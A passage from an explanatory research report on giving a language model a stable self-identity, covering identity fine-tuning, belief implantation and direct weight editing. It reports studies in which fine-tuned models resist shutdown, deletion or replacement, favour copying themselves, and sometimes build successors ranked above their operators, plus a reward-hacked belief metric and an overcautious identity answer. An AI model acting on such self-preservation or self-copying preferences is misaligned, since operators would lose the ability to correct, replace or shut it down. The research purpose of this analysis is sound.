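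Fine-tuning might have changed the internal states so much that the lens could no longer read them, so the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model. The results stayed the same. But a low count shows only an absence of doubt. The trained models also registered much less falsehood when a false statement appeared in the system prompt outside the tag, with a count of 0.31 to 0.34 instead of 1.74. They may have partly stopped checking their prompts. The lens readings also did not predict which claims the prompt-conditioned model would keep under challenge (correlation 0.03).

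Sutradhar and Roger then added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when it acted on the claim and never named the prompt as its source. The training made the model cite the prompt less often and raised the share of claims that survived the challenge from 47% to 55%. It also made the belief rate harder to interpret, because it rewarded almost the same behavior that the belief rate measured. A model could score well by learning not to mention the prompt, without believing the claim any more than before.

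Some failed attempts show how easily this can happen. With one setting, the model reached a perfect belief rate by dropping almost all of its reasoning, which left it nowhere to mention the prompt. The lens is a more independent check because the reward didn't depend on it. After this stage, claims with higher falsehood counts were less likely to survive the challenge (correlation −0.37).

It was also harder to train a larger model to stop citing its prompt. After training on at least 1,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of simple claims, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

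### Whether a model should cite its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger count citing the system prompt as a failure because they want models to believe false things for an experiment. Harbor Lab's line is true, so it is less clear that Tessel should conceal where it learned its name. Kimi K2.5's answer was accurate when it cited its system instructions. Anthropic's prompt marks some recent events as things Claude knows "only from this notice", since they happened after its training data ended. Users who know where a claim came from can judge how much to trust it. Training Tessel never to mention its prompt would remove that information and might teach it to be less open about other things.

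The opposing argument is that if a model cites its system prompt as the source of its name, it may lose the name when the prompt is removed. A user may also find it easier to talk the model out of the name, because the model has already attributed it to an instruction that the user can question. The original Qwen3-8B cited its prompt and gave up almost every claim when challenged. But those claims were false, so the model had good reason to abandon them. The later training greatly reduced citation but made claims only slightly more resistant to challenge, so citing the prompt and giving up claims are not closely tied.

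I think the second argument identifies a real weakness but misplaces it.

The model has no other source for its name, and hiding the citation wouldn't fix that. Sutradhar and Roger regard their method as a research tool and don't propose it for deployed models. If Tessel believed whatever its prompt stated, it would also believe an operator who called it Claude. Citing the prompt does no harm if Tessel still gives the right name without one. Harbor Lab can test this by deleting the line that names the model and asking again.

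## Experiments with fine-tuning on statements about the self

Developers usually train a name into a model's weights by adding questions and answers about the model to post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

The Marin Community, whose developers come from Stanford, Open Athena and many other institutions, has published a set of such conversations for a model called Marin's Latest MoE. One user needs the model's name for a citation. Others write in slang, or exchange a line or two before asking about the model's identity. Some users have a false belief, for example that the model is Gemini or that Nvidia trained it, and the answer corrects them.

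The conversations also cover lineage. When a user asks whether the model is a repackaged DeepSeek, the answer is that its training data includes material derived from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, but that it is still Marin's model. Tessel could answer similarly when a user points out that it writes exactly like ChatGPT, acknowledging the resemblance but keeping its name. When a user asks about the release date, the answer is "That information is not known, so I should not guess." It seems overcautious to give the same answer when a user asks whether the model is a transformer, the standard design for language models.

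Some answers don't fit their questions. The model names the institutions that maintain it both when a user asks how it should introduce itself and when another asks if the organization hosting it also developed it. A model trained on enough examples like these could learn to recite an attribution whenever a question seems to be about its origins, much as Spark answered every identity question with the same greeting.

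### Other models' names in the training data

Developers also have to watch for wrong names in their data, since much of it comes from other models. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes how the developers of GaMS, a Slovene model, replaced answers in which the assistant called itself Qwen. They generated new answers from a short first-person description of GaMS.

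The Swiss AI Initiative had a similar problem with its open model, Apertus. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that some answers in a multilingual dataset contained the name of another model, EuroLLM. The team had GPT-OSS, MiniMax-M2 and Qwen3.5 write new answers under a system prompt that gave them the Apertus identity. This addressed the EuroLLM name, but the July experiments suggest that training on answers in those three models' styles could introduce other wrong names.

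About 250,000 of the 3.7 million text examples for Apertus 1.5 refer to its identity, mostly in their system prompts. None are questions and answers written to teach that identity. In hand testing, the model named another provider in some languages. It may have learned to read its name off the prompt, but this is a guess, because the team didn't train a second version with dedicated questions and answers. The released chat template adds a default prompt with the name when a conversation has none.

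No report seems to measure how often an open model gave the right name before and after identity training, let alone in several languages. A developer could do this at little cost by asking the model the summer survey's eight questions in eight languages at both stages.

### When the model claims its maker made everything

Tülu 3, an open assistant from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was trained on about 940,000 examples, of which only 220 were identity prompts. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Murray, Qi and colleagues found that it sometimes names Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models too. Tülu 3 apparently learned to answer "Who made this AI?" with Ai2, whichever AI the user means.

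The researchers traced the error with a tool that lists features of every training question and answer. It retrieved the 1,000 answer features closest to the mistaken claim, then counted the question features that came with them. Questions about an AI model's creator accounted for 212, nearly as many as there are identity prompts in the whole dataset. The match is convincing, but the researchers didn't retrain Tülu 3 without those prompts to confirm that they caused the error.

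They did run that kind of experiment on another error. About 250 training examples taught models to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 then also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of those examples reduced the error, and so did adding correctly answered questions about real inventions. Harbor Lab could probably protect Tessel's knowledge of other companies in the same way, by mixing in questions such as "Who makes ChatGPT?"

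Apertus 1.5 was trained on over a thousand times as many examples that mentioned its identity, yet it named other providers in some languages. The two models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the form of the examples may matter more than their number.

### Acting on a description

Identity data usually contains the answers the developer wants. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested a harder case, in which a model must learn how to behave from a description of an assistant. They trained GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answered every question in German. The training data contained no examples of the behavior it described.

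The researchers then gave the model a chatbot's name and an ordinary question in English. When the name was Pangolin, a model that had learned to use the description would answer in German. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model behaved correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. The researchers attribute this difference to noise. After training on 300 different paraphrases of each description, the model behaved correctly 17% of the time.

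A two-step version was harder. The model learned from some documents that a company called Latent AI made Pangolin, and from others that Pangolin spoke German. The prompt then mentioned only Latent's assistant, and the best model scored 9%. Even the smallest models could learn to recall a description, which was much easier than acting on it. So a model can correctly describe how an assistant behaves and still not behave that way when it answers as that assistant.

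The models also had trouble reversing what they learned. After training on a sentence that named an invented mayor of a town, a model didn't give the name when asked who the town's mayor was. Harbor Lab should therefore write some documents that put "Tessel" before "Harbor Lab's assistant" and others that reverse the order.

These models are very old, and Slocum and colleagues later got much better results with SDF on a newer one. The experiment also left out the hardest step for Tessel, which is working out that a description applies to itself, because the prompts named or described the chatbot. Berglund and colleagues call what this step requires "self-locating knowledge", which Perry's soldier with amnesia also lacks.

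In a further experiment, a description affected what a model learned later. The researchers rewarded a small LLaMA model for writing positive film reviews and, without telling it, gave a reward about ten times larger for any answer in German. After 500 training steps, a model that had read about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time. A model that hadn't read about Pangolin never discovered the larger reward. After this training, the first model tended to use German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

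### Five answers to what "I" refers to

*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) reports the most direct test of first-person training. Hao and Ho trained models to give one of five answers when asked what "I" means when a language model uses it. This measures beliefs about the model's nature, not its name or maker.

| Trained answer | What "I" refers to | When the model ends |
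|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact trained parameters | When no copy of them exists anywhere |
| Instance | This running process and its conversation | When the process ends, even if someone saves the conversation |
| Family | The whole line of versions and successors | When no member of the line is left |
| Goal | The outcome the model works toward, whatever it is | When no system pursues it |
| Preference | The model's stable preferences, whatever they are | When nothing has those preferences |

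Hao and Ho wrote 100 questions, 25 each on what the model is, what counts as the same model, what changes it can survive and what would end it. Claude Opus 5 paraphrased each question 11 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers for each of the five views, which made 1,200 short conversations per view. Opus 5 then checked that no conversation expressed or implied a wish, an intention, a value judgment or a claim to be conscious. For example, a model might learn that it ends when its parameters are gone, but nothing in the data suggested that this would be bad.

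The researchers used a light form of fine-tuning on five finished open models, including GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. This gave them 25 trained versions, five for each view.

### What the trained models resisted losing

In the first test, the model worked for a company that checked records. An operator proposed a change that would end one thing, such as replacing the model's parameters and deleting every copy of the old ones, and let the model decide. Either decision met the company's needs, so the work gave the model no reason to object. Each model answered each version 64 times.

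Hao and Ho report that each version became more likely to reject the loss of whatever it identified with, by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for instance, 27 for family, 8 for goal and 24 for preference. They describe these as changes from the original models. But the rejection rates in their appendix give different changes when averaged over the five models:

| Trained answer | Rejection rate before and after training | Change from the original models | Gap from the other four trained versions | Published figure |
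|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% → 71% | +18 | +47 | +45 |
| Instance | 29% → 62% | +32 | +55 | +52 |
| Family | 39% → 82% | +43 | +24 | +27 |
| Goal | 69% → 69% | 0 | +8 | +8 |
| Preference | 97% → 91% | −6 | +24 | +24 |

The published figures are close to the difference between the version trained on a given answer and the four versions trained on other answers. The headline count of 72 out of 75 comparisons moving as predicted also seems to rely mostly on this difference. Compared with the original models, only 15 of the 25 comparisons in this first test moved upward.

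The differences between the trained versions are still useful evidence. All of them had the same amount of training, so these differences probably come from what the conversations taught. The original models are a poor baseline for some comparisons. Before training, GPT-OSS refused to decide in most cases, and its rate for losing its parameters is based on nine answers. Without GPT-OSS, the changes are about +21, +29, +41, +16 and 0. The original models also rejected the replacement of their preferences almost every time, so that rate had little room to rise.

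The training seems to have made models less protective of most things while preserving or increasing their protection of the thing they identified with. Of the 20 average rates for the other things, 14 fell. The clearest example is the family versions, which rejected the deletion of their own parameters only 5% of the time, compared with 53% for the original models, but usually objected to ending the model line.

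The pattern has exceptions. Resistance to ending the model line also rose from 39% to 52% in the weights versions, to 72% in the instance versions and to 71% in the preference versions, though none of these had learned that they were a model line. The instance versions also became more resistant to three of the four changes that didn't concern them.

The other two measures came from a second test, in which the model chose three things to carry over to a new deployment and ranked them. Weights versions put the exact parameters first 90% of the time, up from 5%, but preference versions included their preferences among the three 59% of the time, the same as before training.

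The result for family versions depended on how the option was worded. When the option was an archive of earlier checkpoints, the fine-tuned models put it in their top three only about 5% of the time. Hao and Ho then changed the option to the current model series, including "archived checkpoints and planned successors", and the rate rose to 90%, compared with 20% for the original models. The published gains of 55 percentage points for first place and 71 for the top three come from this second wording.

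### Copies

Four of the five answers allow a model to exist in more than one place. Hao and Ho told each model about another deployment with the same parameters, memories, objective and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was the same individual. The original models almost never agreed. The weights versions agreed 70% of the time, the goal versions 80%, the preference versions 83%, and the instance versions never. The family versions agreed only 39% of the time, often because they regarded both deployments as parts of one larger self.

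This result stays close to the training data, which stated outright, for instance, that anything with the same parameters would be the same model. The next test required more inference. In it, an operator proposed to shut the model down, delete its parameters and give its work to either an identical deployment or an unrelated model.

| Version | Approved an identical substitute | Approved an unrelated substitute |
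|---|---|---|
| Original models | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 74% | 18% |
| Family | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 95% | 52% |
| Preference | 84% | 13% |
| Instance | 11% | 5% |

The weights versions had usually refused to let an operator delete every copy of their parameters, but here they usually accepted the deletion of one copy when another would survive. That follows from the definition they had learned. A habit of objecting whenever a prompt mentions deleting parameters would not easily explain it.

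Hao and Ho also asked models to approve an extra copy of themselves that would not benefit the work. Average approval rose from 15% to between 42% and 53% in the four versions that could have copies, and to 24% in the instance versions. Hao and Ho consider this their most important result for safety, because the models developed a preference for self-copying from training that never mentioned one.

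The average combines a large drop in Gemma with increases in the other four models. Gemma approved copying itself 69% of the time before training and between 3% and 12% afterward. Models also became more willing to copy an unrelated deployment, from 0% to between 13% and 29%, so part of the increase may be a general tolerance for copying.

### Successors

In the last tests, the model was in charge of building its replacement. It could train the successor to see itself as a continuation of the model, to put the model's instructions above the operator's, or to follow the operator. The original models chose the operator 96% of the time. The family, goal and preference versions did so only 41% to 46% of the time, and usually chose continuation in the remaining cases. The weights and instance versions chose the operator about 85% of the time.

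Hao and Ho describe this as building a continuation "against the operator's instruction", which overstates the conflict. In the scenario, the operator asks the model to develop a successor and lets it choose the successor's configuration. No instruction forbids continuation. The preference versions still put themselves above the operator 17% of the time, which would worry a developer even though the choice was hypothetical.

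When the model could adjust its successor's training data, each version usually gave more weight to its own view of what a model is, at rates from 67% to 88%. The model might have been trying to continue itself in the successor, or merely to give the successor the same opinion.

A further test separated these possibilities by varying whether the successor kept, for example, the model's own preferences and whether it learned to identify with the preferences it had. The family, goal and preference versions chose to keep their own model line, goal or preferences at least 94% of the time. They rarely chose a successor that held the opinion they were trained on but lacked their model line, goal or preferences. But the original models also kept their preferences 98% of the time, so training can't be the only reason.

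### A belief or a learned part

These results may mean that training changed the models' beliefs about themselves, which in turn changed their choices. A more modest reading is that the models learned a role from the training conversations, and the scenarios then prompted them to play it. The scenarios covered the same subjects as the training (parameters, objectives and preferences), and the models had to choose between fixed options. A model could have learned to treat one of those words as important without any general change in how it regarded itself.

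The substitution test favors the first reading, because the same model gave opposite answers to similar proposals depending on whether its parameters survived. The behavior is also hard to describe as an assigned persona. A short system prompt described the model as an AI system in a company's service or a helpful assistant, but it didn't assign any of the five views, which came from the models' weights.

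A sixth trained answer, reported in the appendix, gave a contrary result. It defined the model as its weights together with its tools, and the model's end as the point when its parameters no longer existed anywhere. The weights versions had learned the same condition for ending, yet the versions trained on this answer rejected the deletion of their parameters only 45% of the time, compared with 71% for the weights versions and 53% for the original models. Hao and Ho suggest that parameters matter less to a model when they are only one part of what it is. That may be so, but the models didn't reliably act on an explicit definition of what would end them.

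The change in wording for the family versions fits either reading. A model that identified with the ongoing model line had no strong reason to save old files, since an archive isn't the line itself. But the new option was also worded much more like the training definition, which mentioned checkpoints and successors.

As a control, Hao and Ho asked three of the models to configure a successor for an unrelated deployment, and the trained versions chose almost as they had for their own successor. Gemma's family version, for example, kept the model line at least 97% of the time in both cases. Perhaps the training taught the models that any AI is its model line, and "I am my model line" only as a special case. In the original copying test, the models somewhat preferred their own deployment, but this preference was already present before training and grew only modestly.

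The results are reasonably good evidence that fine-tuning on first-person statements can affect answers to indirect questions, but weaker evidence that the models changed their beliefs about themselves in particular. The researchers didn't argue with the models, examine their internal states or give them tools to act on a choice. They also trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

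This result is encouraging for Tessel because fine-tuning on 1,200 short conversations had effects well beyond the questions they contained. Training on a name and a maker may carry over to indirect questions as easily, but this is an inference. Hao and Ho didn't have to overcome a rival company's name, and a model's habit of calling itself ChatGPT is probably much stronger than its habit of identifying with its weights.

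### What a correction may lead the model to protect

Harbor Lab might write identity data that goes beyond a name. A sentence such as "I am the Tessel family of models" could help the model answer questions about its version. But in these experiments, models that learned a similar statement became much more willing to let an operator delete one set of weights and less willing to let an operator end the whole line. If Harbor Lab later wanted to replace Tessel with a model built on another company's weights, the statement might make Tessel object. All five views of the self lowered average approval for replacement by an unrelated model.

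Every view that Hao and Ho tested had side effects. Telling Tessel that it is only the current conversation would avoid some of the interest in copies and successors. But the instance versions rejected a restart of their own process about twice as often as the original models, and operators restart a model's processes all the time.

Claims about consciousness may have a similar effect. In *The Consciousness Cluster*, another 2026 study, Chua, Betley and colleagues trained models to claim to be conscious. According to Hao and Ho's summary, this alone led various models to express new preferences about shutdown, the deletion of their weights, memory, monitoring and autonomy. Hao and Ho excluded such claims from their own data, so a description of a model's nature can alter its preferences even if the model doesn't call itself conscious.

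Neither study tested whether teaching a model a plain name and maker has the same effect. In the system-prompt experiments, though, changing the name changed which company GPT-4o favored, so some effect on preferences wouldn't be surprising. Harbor Lab could reduce the risk by limiting the training data to facts it needs Tessel to learn, and by asking Tessel about replacement and shutdown before and after training.

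## How a direct weight edit works, and what it would change in a self-belief

Hao and Ho's fine-tuning changed how models answered questions that never came up in their training conversations, including some about copying and shutdown. Harbor Lab might prefer direct weight editing, which aims to change one fact and leave everything else alone. Most research on it concerns facts about the world, so what follows about Tessel is inference, except where an experiment involved a model's statements about itself.

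### Where a model looks up a fact

Most current methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Space Needle", "is in" and "Seattle".

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which works on each word separately. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Meng and colleagues gave it 1,000 statements that it could complete correctly. They added noise to the words naming the subject, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%. Then they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring a single internal state to its original value. Restoring the state at the subject's last word in layer 15 (of 48) recovered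 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the loss. At that word, the feed-forward parts contributed much more than attention did.

They propose that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model work like a lookup table. When the model processes the word "Needle", one of these layers receives a list of numbers that identifies the subject, called a key. The layer multiplies the key by a matrix of weights to produce another list, called a value, which contains the model's stored information about the subject. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts "Seattle".

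The lookup doesn't always happen at the subject's last word. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive word was "Windows".

### The smallest change that stores a new fact

Let *W* be the layer's weight matrix. The columns of *K* are the keys the layer already handles, and the columns of *V* are the corresponding values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has minimized the total squared error between *WK* and *V*. To insert a new fact with key *k* and value *v*, ROME computes new weights *W′* that minimize the same error between *W′K* and *V*, subject to *W′k* = *v* exactly.

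The solution takes a few lines of algebra. Since *W* is the best fit to the old pairs, it satisfies

*WKK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The extra condition adds one term, in which *L* is a column of numbers still to be found (a Lagrange multiplier):

*W′KK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ + *Lk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing *C* for *KK*ᵀ gives (*W′* − *W*)*C* = *Lk*ᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of *C* gives the edit:

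*W′* = *W* + *L*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

Applying both sides to *k*, and using *W′k* = *v*, gives *L*:

*L* = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The numerator is the difference between the output Harbor Lab wants and the current output. *C* measures how heavily the old keys use each direction, and dividing by it steers the change toward directions they rarely use.

The formula also gives the effect on every other subject. If another subject has the key *q*, its output moves by the same gap (*v* − *Wk*), multiplied by

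*s* = (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*q*) / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

I'll call *s* the spillover, which equals 1 for the edited key. A good edit has a spillover near 1 when the same subject appears in a different sentence, and near 0 for every other subject. Spillover accounts for much of the difficulty with "I".

In practice, an engineer has to estimate all three quantities. ROME places each of 50 short random texts before the subject and averages the resulting keys, so that the edit works in varied contexts. It finds *v* by searching for an output that makes the model complete the sentence with the new object. The search penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "[subject] is a", so that an edit moving the Space Needle to Paris doesn't also stop the model from treating it as a tower. Nobody has a list of everything a model knows, so Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

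### A worked example

Real keys have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first number in a key measures how much the subject resembles a famous chat assistant, and the second measures how much it resembles an unfamiliar product. ChatGPT's key is (1, 0), and the key for an obscure app called Quill is (0, 1). Tessel is an unfamiliar chat assistant, so its key is (1, 1).

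The layer's output also has two numbers, which measure support for OpenAI and for Harbor Lab as the maker. The old weights turn a key (*x*, *y*) into (*x*, 0). They correctly give (1, 0) for ChatGPT, meaning OpenAI, and (0, 0) for Quill, meaning no known maker. They also give OpenAI for Tessel, and Harbor Lab wants to change that output to (0, 1).

The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). If the old text mentions ChatGPT four times and Quill once, *C* is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. So *C*⁻¹*k* = (0.25, 1), and (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k* = 1.25. Dividing the gap by 1.25 gives *L* = (−0.8, 0.8), and the new weights turn (*x*, *y*) into (0.8*x* − 0.8*y*, 0.2*x* + 0.8*y*).

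| Subject | Key | Output before | Output after | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessel | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| ChatGPT | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| Quill | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 |

The edit makes exactly the change Harbor Lab wanted for Tessel and only slightly weakens the link between ChatGPT and OpenAI, but the model now attributes Quill to Harbor Lab. Tessel's key is the sum of the other two, so the changes to their outputs must add up to the whole change in Tessel's. A change to ChatGPT's output counts four times as much as the same change to Quill's, so Quill's output takes four fifths of the total. With thousands of dimensions, it is far easier to avoid such side effects, but subjects with similar keys are still the most likely to be affected. This is why Meng and colleagues tested specificity on closely related subjects, such as other Paris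 landmarks after an edit to the Eiffel Tower.

### Many facts at once, and protected directions

ROME edits one fact at a time, and in one direction only. An edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is…" unchanged. Harbor Lab would need several edits for Tessel's name, its maker and its privacy policy. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new fact to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT only minimizes the total error over old and new facts. In the example above, a single such update would move Tessel's output just 56% of the way to Harbor Lab. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, layers 3 to 8 each take an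 equal share, and MEMIT recalculates what remains after each one. MEMIT can't accept two objects for the same subject and relation, so Harbor Lab could not enter both "I am Tessel" and "I am Penny".

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the method Slocum and colleagues used with little success on detailed false claims, limits the damage more strictly. It first collects the keys of facts to be preserved, using 100,000 triples from Wikipedia. It then confines the edit to directions that these keys hardly use, so that the layer's output for the preserved facts stays the same. In the example, if the preserved facts included ChatGPT but not Quill, AlphaEdit could change only the second direction. ChatGPT's output would stay at exactly (1, 0), while Quill's would absorb the entire gap (leaving aside a penalty AlphaEdit puts on large changes). If the preserved facts included both, no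 direction would be left for correcting Tessel. In a real model some directions always remain, partly because AlphaEdit also treats directions that the keys use very slightly as free. Including those directions makes the protection approximate, and the protection covers only facts that resemble those in the sample.

### Which subject should Harbor Lab edit?

To correct "I am ChatGPT", Harbor Lab has to tell the editing program which word is the subject. The obvious candidates are "ChatGPT", "Tessel" and "I".

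Changing the maker associated with "ChatGPT" to Harbor Lab is technically the easiest edit, because "ChatGPT" is a name with a stable meaning, like "Space Needle". But this edit replaces a true belief with a false one and leaves Tessel calling itself ChatGPT.

Editing what the model associates with the name "Tessel" does little harm and is probably worth doing, since its training data never mentioned Tessel. But the new fact only comes up after the name appears in the prompt or the model's output, and a model that identifies itself as ChatGPT would not normally write it.

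The remaining option is to edit "I", or "you" in the user's question. ROME averages the subject's key over random contexts, which suits a subject like "Space Needle" that means the same thing wherever it appears. But "I" means the user in a user's message, the narrator in a novel, and the patient in a quoted interview. Only the preceding text distinguishes these uses, and averaging over random contexts discards that information. The spillover from Tessel's "I" to everyone else's could then be close to 1. A character in a story might introduce herself as Tessel, and the bank's assistant might have trouble staying in its role as Penny.

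Harbor Lab could instead take the key from one context. Chat software puts a marker before each of the model's turns, so the model's internal state at "I" can reflect that the assistant is speaking. An edit using the key from "I" in the assistant's reply to "What is your name?" might barely affect a user's "I", but it might also barely affect the assistant's own "I" in a different conversation, in which case the correction would work only on that question.

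Some questions would fall outside both versions. "Whose privacy policy applies to this chat?" contains neither "I" nor "you", and the answer may not contain them either. Japanese speakers often omit such pronouns.

| Subject of the edit | Where the correction may not reach | What it may damage |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT" | Tessel's own name | The true fact that OpenAI makes ChatGPT |
| "Tessel" | Any answer in which the model takes itself for ChatGPT | Probably little |
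| "I", averaged over contexts | Questions and answers without a pronoun | Other people's "I", fiction, assigned roles |
| "I", from one context | Other wordings, other languages, longer conversations | Probably less, but nobody has measured it |

The standard set-up also works poorly for edits to "I". Wikipedia articles contain few first-person sentences, so an estimate of *C* based on them would treat a change to "I" as if it affected almost no other text, although the word appears in almost every chat. Harbor Lab should estimate *C* from conversations instead. AlphaEdit also has the opposite problem. If its list of preserved facts includes many first-person sentences, it may rule out most of the directions an edit to "I" would need. ROME's penalty for changing the subject's basic nature relies on the phrase "[subject] is a", which becomes the ungrammatical "I is a".

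These are predictions from the formula. Nobody seems to have traced where a chat model looks up its own name, and the lookup may not happen at the pronoun. Harbor Lab could find where it happens by repeating Meng and colleagues' noise experiment on "Who are you?" Before changing any weights, it could also calculate the spillover from Tessel's "I" to a few thousand other uses of the word, since the formula uses only the keys and *C*.

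### The closest published edits

Nobody appears to have published a direct weight edit that corrects a model's own name or maker. Three studies come fairly close.

The earliest is by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), who tried in *Editing Personality For Large Language Models* to make models express a chosen personality trait (extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism) when giving an opinion on a topic. After an edit for neuroticism, for example, a model might say that the hype around the band Coldplay made it feel overwhelmed. The subject of each edit was the topic, not "I", so the experiment changed what the model said about Coldplay.

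MEND, the only method tested that changed the model's weights, did poorly when judged by the model's answers. It uses a second network trained to turn an example into a weight change. Even after the researchers removed incoherent answers, the edited Llama 2 7B showed the intended trait only 30% of the time, about what guessing among three traits would give. With examples in the prompt instead of an edit, the figure was 72%. Yet MEND scored slightly higher than those examples on a measure based on the probability the model assigned to prewritten answers. An edit might therefore raise the probability of the word "Tessel" without changing what the model writes, so Harbor Lab should judge an edit by Tessel's answers.

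A second study, *FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to editing a fact about the model's maker. It adapts AlphaEdit to help companies prove that someone has copied their model. The method plants secret pairs of phrases in the weights. In one illustration, the model answers "MICROSOFT" when given the text "MODEL OWNER". Planting ten pairs takes under two minutes, and 94–100% of the pairs still work after further fine-tuning.

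This still differs from correcting a self-belief, because the owner checks for an exact, confidential phrase. Wang and colleagues deliberately don't require the edit to work on paraphrases, since a pair that responded to more wordings would also produce more false matches. They compute the key from the phrase alone, whereas ROME averages it over many contexts. Harbor Lab would need an answer that holds however the user asks, so it can't assume that its edit would be as durable.

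The third study used "I" as the subject of its edits. In *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries* (2025), Hwang, Kim and colleagues took questions from the Myers-Briggs personality test, such as whether emotional resonance or factual arguments persuade the model more. For a model that leaned toward emotion, they wrote out the question and the start of an answer, "I usually feel more persuaded by", set the new object to "factual", and applied a variant of ROME. They took the key from "I" in that context and made 12 such edits for each trait.

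They then had the edited models reply to messages from a collection of emotional conversations, and GPT-4o judged how strongly the replies expressed the trait. The score for "thinking" (as opposed to "feeling") rose from 36.5% to 62.0% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only from 38.1% to 44.4% in the larger Mistral 7B. Averaged over all eight traits, the gains were about 12 and 5 percentage points. A plain instruction in the prompt lowered Qwen's "thinking" score to 30.5% but raised Mistral's to 58.5%, well above the 44.4% achieved by the edits.

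This experiment measured how models present themselves, and it shows, encouragingly, that edits to "I" can affect replies to messages quite unlike the edited questions. But a personality trait can shift by degrees, while Tessel has to produce one particular name. The 12 edits also all pushed in the same direction, so it wouldn't matter much if some partly overwrote others, whereas edits for a name, a maker and a privacy policy would each need to survive intact.

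The study provides less evidence about specificity. Hwang and colleagues checked that replies remained natural and coherent and that the models could still write code. Harbor Lab would also have to check whether Tessel's name had leaked into stories, quotations and the model's ideas about its users.

### Where models mark their own messages

An edit to "I" would be easier to confine if the model's internal states distinguished its own words from other people's. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* found this distinction in 13 of 25 models. Li and colleagues call it a self-index, and they also tested whether the models use it.

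When each model was asked who had written a message, seven of the 13 models with the mark recognized their own messages, and none of the 12 without it did. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" (meaning the assistant) with 77% probability for its own messages and at most 7% for the others.

To test whether the mark caused the recognition, Li and colleagues changed it while six of the models were running, one of them in two modes. In each layer, they found the eight directions in which the model's state differed most between its own message and the same text from a user. They ran the model on the user's version, recorded the state's values along those directions, and copied them into the run where the text was the model's own. If *x* is the state being edited, *y* the state from the other run and *B* the matrix of directions, the edited state is *x* + (*yB* − *xB*)*B*ᵀ. The rest of the state stays the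 same.

After this change, all six models rarely identified their own messages as theirs, answering "you" at most 7% of the time. The reverse change made them attribute the user's messages to themselves more often, but the effect varied greatly, closing between 9% and 126% of the original gap between the two kinds of message. Above 100%, a model attributed the user's text to itself more readily than its own. Changing eight random directions had a much smaller effect. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two-digit numbers, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the results.

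The mark also affected behavior when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, a message announced that its writer would choose the secret number. Models that treated the message as their own acted as the chooser, and the same edits could make them switch roles. Only some models played the game well enough for this test.

Part of the mark may come from formatting. Qwen's chat software adds an empty reasoning block to the model's own messages. When Li and colleagues removed it, the model's probability of claiming those messages fell from 79% to 10% in non-reasoning mode. But formatting can't fully explain the mark, because copying the mark into a user's message made the model claim that message even without the block.

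A model can recognize a message as its own without knowing its own name. The researchers wrote the texts, and the models claimed any that the chat software labeled as theirs, so a model could pass this test perfectly while believing that it was ChatGPT.

The mark could help Harbor Lab only indirectly. If it is present in the key for "I", an edit could target the assistant's "I" and leave the user's alone. The test texts contained no first-person words, so this is untested. The mark may also depend on the model. Qwen3.6-27B has the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no mark, and Li and colleagues suspect this is due to differences in training.

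### Changing a conversation's stored states

A model also keeps a record of its internal states as a conversation goes on. When it processes a word, each attention layer saves some numbers that later words can consult, which spares the model from rereading everything before each new word. Engineers call this store the KV cache. (Its keys and values are unrelated to the ones in ROME.)

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, tested whether a model's description of itself depends on these stored states. They used Qwen3-32B and a conversation that had gradually led the model to present itself as a conscious being. Lu and colleagues had already identified a direction in the model's internal states that runs from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and demons, to the ordinary helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin moved the stored states about 15% along this direction toward the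 assistant, in 16 of the layers and only for the model's own past messages. They did not change the text of the conversation.

They then asked each model "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a "language model". On 12 further questions about subjects such as experience and morality, a score for how strongly the model played the conscious character fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a 0–9 scale.

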